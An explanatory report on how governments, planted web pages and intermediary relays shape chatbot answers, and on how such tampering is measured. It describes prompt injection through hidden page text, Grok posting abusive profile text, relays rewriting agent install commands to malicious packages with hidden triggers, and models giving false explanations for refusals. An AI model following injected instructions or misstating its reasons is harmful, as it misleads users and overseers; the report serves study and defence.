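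In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to obtain documents from the seller, such as a usage policy and a description of the model, and to give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Federal employees may therefore have more documents to consult than ordinary customers do. But if a company finds it cheaper to maintain one model for everyone, the government contract will also shape the answers the public gets, even though the public hasn't seen the contract's terms.

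The European Union leaves more to the company. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. OpenAI has until January 2027 to assess and reduce risks, including those to fundamental rights, elections, public security and minors, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* adds that OpenAI must pay for a yearly outside audit and give vetted researchers access to data, and that violations can bring fines of up to 6% of global revenue. The designation isn't a finding that OpenAI did anything wrong.

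Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), OpenAI has to decide, for instance, whether ChatGPT should respond to a question about a candidate with a link to official information or a refusal, because the EU has not given it a list of forbidden answers. Researchers and auditors may learn about these choices, but the law doesn't require OpenAI to put a notice beside each answer they affect. It is also unclear which answers the law covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the law's duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, and many answers involve no search.

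In October 2025, about a week before a national election, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice. It had tested four chatbots, and in more than half the cases they recommended one of the same two parties, whatever views the voter had described. The authority also urged providers to stop their chatbots from giving such advice. Providers didn't have to comply, and one that did could have its chatbot decline without mentioning the regulator.

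### Do the effects cross borders?

China's measures cover services offered in mainland China, and the American order covers federal purchases. Restrictions on speech may still affect readers elsewhere, and the most direct evidence comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 the board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, sent questions in English from Australia to ten models, hosted mostly in the United States. It asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising authority, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States have no such laws or rarely use them.

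The models refused 34% of the requests about the first group and 14% of those about the second. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wouldn't write a flyer against the King of Thailand and mentioned the Thai laws against insulting the monarch, although the request came from Australia. Liu and colleagues found something similar in American models, which refused 23% of requests about China and none of the same requests about foreign countries.

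Both studies show that naming a different country can change the answer, but the reason is less certain. A model might refuse to write a protest flyer to protect the user, since the flyer can put its author in prison in Riyadh but probably not in London. The board's other results fit this explanation. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, they often cited safety and legal risk rather than approval of the government. If so, the foreign law would still affect the answer, but only because the model treats it as a danger. Other possible causes are companies' own caution and government-shaped training text, which can slant a model. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* reports the board's suggestion that companies might have weighed their risks and liabilities.

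Restrictions can reach other countries in at least two other ways. If they are in the model's weights, every copy has them, wherever it runs. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell how much of what they measured came from the weights and how much from the companies' services. Companies may also use one policy worldwide because it is easier. Calvet-Bademunt notes that many do, so rules made abroad may shape the answers American voters get. This is plausible, but a shared policy doesn't show that answers have changed.

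People also use chatbots from other countries directly. *When chatbots become 'answer engines'* (Mehmeti, 2026) describes a test in which a team in Kosovo asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Russia's Alice 100 questions about Kosovo, the Balkans and other disputed subjects. Alice refused and evaded questions the most. DeepSeek was about as accurate as ChatGPT, so a model from a country with strict rules may still answer well on subjects its government cares less about.

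A better way to test whether a rule causes a chatbot's answers to change would be to ask the same version of a model the same questions before and after the rule takes effect, from inside and outside the country. The January 2027 deadline for ChatGPT is a good opportunity to do this, provided that OpenAI doesn't change the model for other reasons at the same time.

### Protection or censorship

People who see these rules as protection can point to real victims. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harms from chatbots, many of them involving children. One family found that chatbots had drawn their 13-year-old daughter, who later died by suicide, into sexual conversations she hadn't started. Voters are also harmed when a chatbot steers them to the wrong party, even if they never find out. Calvet-Bademunt, who worries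 about censorship, agrees that governments should tackle cyberattacks and sexualised images of children.

The objection is that protective laws often reach much further. *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, criticises a law whose main requirements take effect in July 2027. Companies will have to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from encouraging minors to take drugs or kill themselves, and from giving them "excessive praise or flattery". FIRE asks how anyone is to know how much praise is excessive. Flattery can do harm, and OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it was too flattering, but OpenAI could judge for itself how much was too much. A company that faces fines and private lawsuits has a reason to prevent even praise that a court might allow.

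The refusals in Chinese models may be an extreme case of the same caution. A company that risks punishment for answering but not for refusing will tend to refuse too much, and the 42% refusal rate for mere criticism fits this pattern. Companies can also be too cautious without government pressure. The Future of Free Speech found in 2024 that the vague usage rules of leading chatbots often restricted speech unduly, though some models had become more open by April 2025.

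The effect of a rule depends largely on how precise it is and whom it protects. A company can test whether its chatbot encourages a child to take drugs, but to test for threats to "social stability" it has to guess what officials will object to. A rule against such threats mainly protects the officials. The EU's duty to reduce risks to elections serves voters as well as governments, but it is vague enough that OpenAI could satisfy it by making ChatGPT say less about politics. Protective laws can also do too little. NPR found that some state laws drafted with heavy industry input exempt most of the popular chatbots.

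### Authorised but undisclosed

A Chinese company has authority under Chinese law to train its model to steer would-be petitioners towards official channels. But the change fails the disclosure test if the user gets a polite answer that looks complete, with no sign that a rule shaped it. An American or European company would fail the same test if it quietly made its chatbot vaguer about political candidates to satisfy a regulator.

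A user who gets a bare refusal knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere. This is harder to tell from a deflection, and impossible to tell from an answer that simply leaves facts out. A false explanation can be worse than silence. The Oversight Board found that models asked for flyers criticising Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince claimed a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. Because a model's explanation can be false, a notice that users can trust has to come from the company.

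Informal pressure can fail both tests, because an official's letter isn't a law and users would have no way to know if a company quietly gave in. In 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, complained in a letter that a chatbot's unfavourable ranking of Trump on antisemitism was "objectively" wrong. He never sued, but FIRE thinks the threat put considerable pressure on the company to change its answers. Mchangama writes in *Chatbots Deserve Free Speech Rights* that none of the companies' transparency schemes include government requests to censor AI, and proposes a public repository of such requests.

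The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer, and to name the country and the restriction. A company could do this fairly easily for a filter or a line in the system prompt, because it knows when they apply. It may not know when a model's training has made an answer more cautious. To detect this, the company could run Liu's test on its own models, changing only the country in each request, and publish the differences.

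## Planted web pages that a model reads when it answers

Anyone with a website can try to change a chatbot's answers without help from a provider or a government. Unlike text planted in training data, a page that the chatbot fetches while answering can take effect within a day. It can lose its effect just as quickly if the search system drops it.

### From the question to the cited page

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a turmeric supplement is safe with warfarin. The chatbot turns the question into one or more search queries, and a search engine ranks the pages that match. Software picks out the most relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The model writes an answer from those passages, usually with links.

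Many systems choose passages by converting the question and each passage into lists of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. They score each passage by multiplying its list with the question's, entry by entry, and adding up the results. With only two numbers per list, the question might become (0.8, 0.6), a hospital's general page on blood thinners (1, 0), and a seller's page headed "Is turmeric safe with warfarin?" (0.6, 0.8). The hospital's page scores 0.8 and the seller's 0.96. The score measures how closely the subjects match, not whether the page is true. That is probably one reason people who write for chatbots like to use questions as headlines.

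Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, work in a similar way and reach more than 2 billion people. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches over 40 days for *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. An overview appeared for 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others. The first page of ordinary results for the same search left out 29.8% of the websites the overviews cited, so a reader who looked through that page would not see all of the summary's sources.

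A planted page can contain a false claim that the model accepts as true. It can also contain an instruction that the model follows, such as a sentence telling AI systems to recommend a certain brand. The second method is called *prompt injection*, and Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) compares it to leaving a fake instruction inside a document for an assistant to read. The instruction may be in text that human visitors can't see, so someone who opens the page to check it may find nothing wrong.

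### The BBC's hot dog test

In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily a false web page could change chatbots' answers. He published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, with himself in first place. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he credited himself with eating 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the ranking. Anthropic's Claude did not, though it may not have found the page yet.

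Germain also invented traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. During his interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the host searched for them, and the AI Overview described one who kept three hoops spinning while managing traffic in Miami.

Companies were already doing this for money. A maker of cannabis gummies had got AI answers to falsely describe its products as "free from side effects". Answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey and the best companies for gold retirement accounts came from press releases promoting the firms that ranked highly. Germain also found a review of a medical product that relied on a fake study the company had put online. He didn't measure how often such answers occur.

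After the story came out, Google's overview said that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT made up a hypothetical ranking of four other journalists and, when Gizmodo asked for real information, dismissed Germain's claim as misleading or humorous. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with a page of her own, but failed. Germain's best explanation is that other pages were discussing his claim by then, including his own BBC article calling it false, which would mean that debunking a story can raise its ranking.

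On 15 May 2026 Google reworded its spam policies to cover "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses". Sites that break the policies may rank lower in the results or disappear from them. According to PPC Land (2026), the change added no new rules, and Google said it wanted to clarify that the existing ones also apply to AI answers. The policy applies only to Google Search. India TV reports that OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment when the BBC asked about their defences.

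### Why some questions are easier to corrupt

Suppose a chatbot reads five pages before it answers. Hospitals, regulators and pharmacies have written many pages about ibuprofen and warfarin, so a planted page would have to outrank nearly all of them to be read, and the other four would still contradict it. If only two pages discuss a new supplement, the chatbot reads the planted page however low it ranks. Researchers call a subject with so little reliable coverage a *data void*. Germain's page had no competition because nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating journalists.

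Planted pages can also work on subjects that many other pages cover. Plenty of pages discuss deodorant, yet the American radio programme Marketplace reports that a researcher got ChatGPT to recommend an invented brand over real ones. Germain cites a study of questions about the best product of some kind. In roughly 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first. Perhaps very few pages on such subjects are by people with nothing to sell, and those are the pages that would correct a false claim. Germain advises trusting chatbots on common knowledge, such as Plato's main ideas, and being much more careful with product recommendations, local businesses and news.

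### Two measurements of the Pravda network

The best-known dispute about planted pages concerns Pravda, a group of pro-Kremlin websites whose articles have also appeared in Common Crawl. ITC.ua reports that the group published 3.6 million articles in one year.

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, tested ten chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They asked about 15 false stories that the Moscow-based network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025, and the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. ITC.ua gives more exact figures, 33.55% for repeating a story and 18.22% for giving no answer. These percentages are consistent with 450 responses, three per story from each chatbot.

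*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reported a very different result. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern, asking each chatbot every question four times in each city, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, or 8%, nearly all from Copilot, and only four of those answers used the links to support a false claim.

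Part of the gap could come from easier questions. Five of the 13 came from NewsGuard's report, and five asked about narrow details that only Pravda sites had covered. The other three were about false claims that reputable media had widely debunked. But even if all 21 bad answers came from the ten harder questions, their rate would be only 6.6%.

The researchers also object that NewsGuard counted an answer as repeating a story even when the chatbot flagged the story as disinformation. An earlier NewsGuard audit, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, counted 181 of 570 answers as repetitions, and 29 of those carried a caveat. Excluding those 29 lowers the rate from 31.75% to 26.7%. If the 2025 audit was similar, caveats account for about five percentage points of the nearly 30-point gap.

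The choice of chatbots may explain more. NewsGuard tested six that the other study left out, including Perplexity, Meta AI and Claude. If the four shared chatbots had repeated false stories only 5% of the time in NewsGuard's audit, the other six would have had to average about 53%, which seems too high for this to be the whole explanation. Timing could also matter, because the second test came nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report. By then, providers could have blocked Pravda sites, and news coverage of the report could have filled some of the voids. The wording of the questions may account for the rest. The researchers say that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters and never published the full set, so nobody can rerun its audit exactly.

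Neither percentage measures how often an ordinary user gets Russian propaganda, because both teams chose questions about known false stories. The 416 answers also come from only 13 questions, and a different 13 might well give a different rate. Both teams tested chatbots from spring 2025, whose models are now well out of date.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* attributes the Pravda links to gaps in reliable information rather than to manipulation. None of the links appeared in answers about the widely debunked claims, which is evidence that gaps matter. But this doesn't rule out manipulation, because a propagandist can fill a gap on purpose, and a network that publishes millions of articles on details nobody else covers will fill many. The researchers acknowledge that somebody may also create gaps artificially. Their result is reassuring for people who ask general questions about the war in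 Ukraine, but less so for someone checking an odd rumour, who will ask the kind of narrow question that brings up Pravda. About a third of the answers that linked to Pravda without supporting the claim presented its sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

### Websites written for chatbots

*Pro-Israel website publishes hundreds of reports to shape responses of AI chatbots* (Cakirtekin, 2026) summarises the Guardian's analysis of the Hanover Institute, a website with Israeli government funding. In August 2026 the site published 124 reports in nine days, 73 of them in two days. Together they contain more than 560,000 words. Nearly every headline was a question someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?" The reports cite UN agencies and Amnesty International, but the Guardian found that they consistently frame the information in ways that reduce criticism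 of Israel.

Piro, the firm that made the site, advertises content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". It has received $900,000 from the Israeli government, according to *Israel creates fake think tank in apparent bid to influence AI chatbots* (Gokmen, 2026). A NewsGuard analyst told the outlet that broke the story that models favour concrete statistics and strong citations, which these reports all have. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, believes the site is influencing chatbots' responses, though not the polls. The size of any effect is unknown.

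Candidates for office do this too, often for harmless reasons. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a man running for the board of a transit district near Denver. Chatbots told voters that the position wasn't a real office, so he got profiles on the election site Ballotpedia for himself and his opponents. Point.md's *Политики в США научились менять информацию о себе у чат-ботов*, a Russian-language summary of a New York Times report, describes how Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's legislature, added questions and answers about himself to his website, and a chatbot began using them. Lloyd published the answers under his own name, so a link to the page shows voters whose view they are getting.

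Consultants offer to do much more. Reuters' *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* describes a proposal from the firm Visigent to the campaign of Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. Visigent suggested creating hundreds of policy pages and citations, buying placements on sites that chatbots already cite, and posting on Reddit. It would keep changing the content until chatbots' answers matched the candidate's platform. Visigent charges political clients from $5,000 a month, or up to $50,000 with paid placements, and its presentation listed a top success fee of $200,000. Minogue's campaign didn't comment, and it is unclear whether the campaign accepted the proposal. Whether such a plan is tampering depends mostly on whether readers can see who paid for the placements and posts.

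Some sites completely hide who runs them. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited fake local newspapers shortly before the midterm elections. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 articles, all about the Democrat Sean McCann. When NPR asked which House candidates in his Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed McCann first and linked to the Beacon. The Beacon belongs to a group of 37 websites, 36 of which were registered within the same eight minutes. NPR couldn't find out who runs them. McCann didn't respond to its questions, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement.

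NPR asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search 37 questions about ten races. ChatGPT cited the group in 19 answers, 17 of which cited a fake local newspaper. It also cited one of the sites every time NPR asked about the positions of five city council candidates. Gemini and Google Search never cited the group, although Gemini declined to answer seven questions. NPR asked each question only once, so ChatGPT's count might be somewhat higher or lower in another run, but luck can hardly explain the difference between 19 answers and none.

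Real newspapers may have made this easier, because many of them block AI companies' crawlers, which take articles without sending readers back. The fake papers explicitly allow the crawlers. As a result, a chatbot can find little reliable information about a race even when local reporters have covered it well.

### Grok and the text in users' profiles

In August 2026 users of X found that Grok would repeat the text of a user's profile word for word if they asked. They filled their profiles with text that falsely accused Musk of crimes and called for him to be killed, and Grok posted it under its own name. The posts soon disappeared, but screenshots are still circulating. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* notes that xAI made no formal statement. The "prompt-injection glitch" explanation came from Grok, and it is weak evidence because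 Grok has previously denied, wrongly, being told what to say.

"Prompt injection" describes this case only loosely. The users openly told Grok to repeat the text, so it didn't have to follow an instruction hidden in the profile or treat the profile's claims as true. The reply was deceptive because someone who saw only Grok's post, or a screenshot of it, couldn't tell that Grok was quoting. Quotation marks and the name of the profile's owner would have removed most of the deception, though not the abuse. Attribution helps in a similar way when a model answers from retrieved web pages. A reader who sees "According to the Kalamazoo Beacon, McCann has the most detailed plan" at least knows where to start checking.

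### How well the defences work

Providers can mark fetched text as source material and train the model to take instructions only from the provider, the app maker and the user. This makes the model less likely to obey a web page but doesn't rule it out, because the model receives everything, including the marks, as one sequence of tokens. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) concludes that the root cause of prompt injection remains unsolved. The attack it describes, which made Grok hand over users' chats, still worked in late August, about two months after xAI learned of it. Providers can also limit what the model can do after it reads a stranger's page, but this protects private data better than it protects the answer from tampering. These measures would not have stopped Germain, whose page needed no hidden instructions.

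Ranking sources by reliability helps against false pages, and Google seems to have improved at it. Lily Ray, the search specialist whose tip led to Germain's test, found that AI Overviews now cite 38% fewer of the lists in which a company puts itself first (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). Of the AI answers that do use such a list, 83% leave out the company that wrote it. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in overviews were more credible on average than those on the first page of ordinary results. An earlier study had found the opposite, but it sorted sites into broad classes, while Xu's team gave each site a score.

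Outside Google the evidence is more mixed. Jordan Haines runs a service that tracks what chatbots tell people about progressive candidates. In 2025 he saw Reddit comments turn up in AI answers the next day, but by October 2026 he thought models had become "pretty savvy" about sources. NPR's test that same month suggests he is too optimistic about ChatGPT.

A site's reputation is also a poor guide to a page that anybody can write on. Cornell research reported by 404 Media found that *deep-research agents*, which search the web and write up what they find, cited user-written pages, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, for about half of all queries. Such pages made up nearly a quarter of their citations. The paper, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), simulates planted comments and edits by inserting them between the web and the agent, without changing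 any real site. It describes the weakness as structural, because protecting answers from planted text makes them less useful. For example, a Reddit thread may give a traveller the best answer about a small hotel. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, sees this as a problem for Google's new policy, because Google can drop a spammer's own site from its results but can hardly drop Reddit.

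A chatbot could also require several sources to agree before it repeats a claim. Suppose each of three newspapers has a 5% chance of printing a false claim. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three print it is 0.0125%. If one person secretly owns all three, the chance is 5% again. Whoever runs the Beacon has 37 sites, so counting sites is useless unless the software also checks for a common owner. Registration times showed that these sites were connected, as did the identical description that the ten fake newspapers shared at first, but a more careful operator would avoid both clues. Requiring agreement would also keep chatbots from answering questions about many city council races, where there may be only one honest page.

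Visible citations let readers check an answer, but few people seem to use them. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. They also compared 98,020 claims from AI Overviews with the cited pages. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and another 7.0% didn't appear in the text that the team's software could retrieve. At these rates, an answer with ten claims has about a 69% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, or less if the errors cluster in the same answers. Claims with more credible sources weren't noticeably more faithful to them, so better ranking won't fix this.

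A link also doesn't show what kind of site it leads to. The Beacon looked like a newspaper, and of the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without supporting a false claim, only one explicitly flagged a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. So far, links have probably been more useful to investigators than to readers. NPR could count fake newspapers in ChatGPT's answers only because ChatGPT displays its sources.

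Providers could make links more useful to everyone else by stating beside each one who publishes the page and who paid for it. This would be easy for the Hanover Institute, whose site already discloses both. A chatbot could at least warn that the Beacon site is a few weeks old, lists no owner and has covered only one candidate.

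## Answers swapped or rewritten on the way to the reader

Even if a chatbot reads reliable pages and writes a correct answer, the reader can receive a different one, because another company's computers may handle the text in between. Someone who asks a question on OpenAI's own site deals only with OpenAI and its contractors, but people who use a model through another company's app or a reseller often depend on an intermediary as well, and may not know it.

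Engineers call these intermediaries routers or relays. A relay accepts questions in one standard format, passes them to OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider, and sends back the answers. People use relays to get many models through one account, often at a lower price, and sometimes in countries where the provider doesn't sell access. Relays are especially common with *agents*, programs in which a model takes actions, such as running commands on the user's computer. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) reports that roughly 88% of mainstream agents are set up to send traffic through a relay.

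### Where the encryption ends

Browsers and apps protect their connections with TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. When an app connects to a server, it checks the server's identity, and the two computers agree on a secret key. They use the key to scramble everything they send and to detect any change made on the way. A stranger on the same café Wi-Fi can't read an answer about ibuprofen, and can't delete a word from it without the app detecting the change.

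This protection covers only the stretch between the two computers that share the key. If an app reaches the model through a relay, the app's encrypted connection ends at the relay. The relay decrypts the question and sends it to the provider over a second encrypted connection, then decrypts the answer and encrypts it again for the app. Both connections are secure, but the question and the answer exist as plain text on the relay's computer. If the relay's operator deletes the word "not" from the answer, the app receives a properly encrypted wrong answer, and all its security checks succeed.

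A relay's operator doesn't have to break into anything, because the user or the app maker chose the relay. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) calls such a relay a machine-in-the-middle "by design" and proposes running it inside protected hardware that hides the text from the operator.

Relays can also form chains. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes a developer who buys access from a reseller. The reseller gets it from a wholesaler, the wholesaler uses the routing service OpenRouter, and OpenRouter passes the question to the company running the model. All four can read and change the text, but the developer picked only the reseller. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* points out that if one of them changes an answer, the others can't tell.

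### Relays that rewrote commands

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of how relays abuse this position. The researchers bought access to 28 relays from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted on Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. According to Crosley's post, which draws on the full paper, they opened an account with each relay and connected a coding agent to it inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where commands can do no lasting harm. The agent worked on programming tasks and ran every command that came back, while software checked for unexpected network connections and changed files.

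Nine of the 428 relays, one paid and eight free, rewrote the model's commands so that the agent would run or install something the attacker controlled. The edit can be as small as swapping two letters. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker changes a command to install the software package "requests" so that it installs "reqeusts", a harmful package the attacker has already put online.

Two of the nine dishonest relays tampered only under certain conditions. One did not tamper during the first 50 requests. The other altered commands only in projects written in the programming languages Rust or Go, and only when the agent seemed to be running commands without asking its user first. A quick trial would have missed both, and other relays may have had triggers that the researchers never set off. Only one of the 28 paid relays was dishonest, which is too few to show whether paid relays are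 safer than free ones.

The researchers also set up poorly protected relays as bait. Other operators added these to their own chains, and soon traffic from 440 coding sessions was passing through the researchers' machines. The people running those sessions could see only the first relay in the chain, so they had no way to know this was happening. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking for permission.

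The study looked only for altered commands, so it would have missed a relay that cut the warning about bleeding from an answer about ibuprofen. The 2% figure therefore doesn't show how often relays change ordinary chat text. Commands are probably the more tempting target, because a changed command can hand over passwords or money within seconds, while a changed sentence has to persuade a person before anyone gains from it. Someone used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in traffic sent through 17 of the free relays.

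Changing a sentence in an answer is technically no harder than changing a command, and it is harder to guard against because nobody can list every permitted sentence about a drug such as warfarin. An agent's owner can, however, allow only commands that use listed websites and packages. In simulated tests by Liu, Shou and colleagues, this blocked every ordinary attack, although an attacker who knew about the list could always get around it.

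In a later study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent programming and setup questions to 20 relays and screened 3,332 responses for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses. They confirmed no case of tampering. If the responses were independent, the rate of tampering that their method could confirm is very likely below 0.09%.

The two results are compatible. Most of the relays in the first study were free ones from Chinese-language communities, while Wu's team chose services with English websites, public prices and card payment. The questions in the second study were also single requests with no agent attached, so a relay that tampers only when an agent is running unattended would not have altered the answers.

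### Paying for one model and getting another

In *model substitution*, a relay passes the text on unchanged but gets it from a cheaper model than the one the customer asked for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. They found the services by searching the program code behind research papers, and 187 papers had used at least one of them. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

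The researchers tested three of these services in depth, trying eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each. That made 24 *endpoints*, each being one model offered by one service. They identified the models with LLMmap, a program that asks a set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised, and another three matched the right model unusually poorly. When the researchers tried LLMmap on endpoints they had built themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of those running the advertised model. At that rate, 24 correctly labeled endpoints would produce about one false alarm, so chance can't explain eleven mismatches.

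The eleven cases differ, though. One looks like fraud, because the service sold GPT-4o-mini at 9% above OpenAI's price and its answers matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. In four other cases the match was a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and few resellers would knowingly supply a more expensive model than the one they sold. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, another small downloadable model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. The more likely explanation seems to be that LLMmap correctly detected a change but misidentified the model, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can keep up with the original on standard tests.

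Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam when accessed through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of the three unofficial resellers. One question was about a patient in labour with major bleeding who asks to be moved to a better-equipped hospital. Google's service gave the right answer in all three attempts, while all three resellers gave the same wrong answer every time.

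Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three services. The researchers' best guess is that the resellers used the real model but turned off or shortened the reasoning it does before it answers. Wrong settings, cut-off input or a hidden rewording of the question could also have made the answers worse. A customer can therefore get the model they paid for and still get dangerous medical answers. The three services' answers also agreed with Google's almost equally often, between 49.57% and 49.65% of the time. A shared wholesaler would explain this similarity, but there is no direct evidence of one.

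Zhang and colleagues say that a match with another model supports the claim of substitution but doesn't prove it, and doesn't show what the operator intended. Their test results cover only three of the 17 services, between September and December 2025, and four of the 17 have since closed.

Wu and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, in October 2026. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it could answer and that at least two of three cheaper models could not. They sent each question five times to the relays and to the official services. For at least one model, nine of the 20 relays gave results significantly different from those of the official services, and six of them did so again about two weeks later. At the worst relay, requests for Claude Opus 5 returned correct answers 41% of the time, compared with 100% through Anthropic.

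Here too, substitution is only one possible cause of poor results. One relay did badly partly because it refused harmless questions 29 times in 135 responses, while the official service refused once. Another relay seemed to put its own coding software between the customer and the model.

Three relays may also have been adding hidden instructions. For one question, the official service counted 36 input tokens, while each of these relays counted more than 4,400. The difference is about the size of a long system prompt. If a relay adds one, its customers get answers shaped by instructions that neither they nor the provider wrote. The relays might instead have inflated the count, and at least one of them charges for the extra tokens. Customers can't tell from the answer or the bill which happened.

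Paying more doesn't reliably protect users. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave significantly different answers, compared with two of the ten that didn't, but with so few relays the difference could be chance. Zhang's team found no link between price and accuracy among its 24 endpoints.

### Testing for a substitute from outside

A model's answers vary by chance, so comparing two answers can't reveal a swap. An auditor has to collect many answers from both the relay and a trusted source, usually the provider's own service, and compare how often each answer occurs.

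Suppose an auditor asks the official model 100 times for a random number between 1 and 10, and 70 of the answers are 7. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own bias, so the answers can help tell models apart. Two batches of 100 answers will rarely match exactly, even when both come from the official model, so the auditor raises the alarm only when the counts of 7s differ by at least 14. If the official model answers 7 with a probability of 70%, this threshold gives a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

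The relay then returns 7 in 50 of its 100 answers. The difference is 20, so the auditor concludes that something has probably changed. The auditor would detect a substitute that returns 7 half the time in about 83% of such tests. With a lower threshold, the auditor would catch more substitutes but also accuse more honest relays. An auditor who checks 20 honest relays this way has a better than even chance of accusing at least one.

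Model Equality Testing, a method that Gao, Liang and Guestrin published in 2025, applies this idea to whole answers. A program measures how much the relay's answers differ from the reference answers. It then repeatedly mixes the two sets, splits the mixture at random and measures the difference again. If both sets come from the same model, the original difference should be similar to those from the random splits. The program flags the relay if the original difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, so it should flag an honest relay in about 5% of tests.

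Gao's team used the method on 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that didn't fit Meta's original weights. Anyone can download those weights, so the team could run the reference model themselves. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 4.67% of the tests where the endpoint served the advertised model and missed 18.67% of the substitutions. A pass is therefore weak evidence that an endpoint serves the advertised model, especially when the substitute would be closely related to it.

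A method from July 2026 needs only one word per answer. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, gave 165 models ten small tasks, such as naming a random animal, choosing a favourite colour or flipping a coin. Each model did every task in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, usually 30 times. For each of the 40 combinations of task and language, a program measures how far the relay's answers are from the reference answers, on a scale from 0 (the same answers equally often) to 1 (no answer in common). It accepts the relay's claim if the average distance is below a threshold.

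When the threshold was set to make false alarms and missed substitutes equally common, each occurred 7.3% of the time. Using only eight of the combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, raised the error rate to 10.6%. The full survey cost $34.44, or about 21 cents per model, so a regulator or a newspaper could afford to run such checks every day.

An error rate of 7.3% is still high if most relays are honest. If 100 of 1,000 relays used a substitute, the test would catch about 93 of them and wrongly flag about 66 of the 900 honest ones, so four in ten alarms would be false. The error rate may be higher in practice, because Bruckner measured it by comparing two halves of the same collection of answers, while an auditor would compare a relay with another service, possibly on another day. When Bruckner compared the same model at different companies, 10 of 34 pairs differed so much that they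 looked like different models. Either many companies alter the models they host, or the test flags harmless differences in how they run them.

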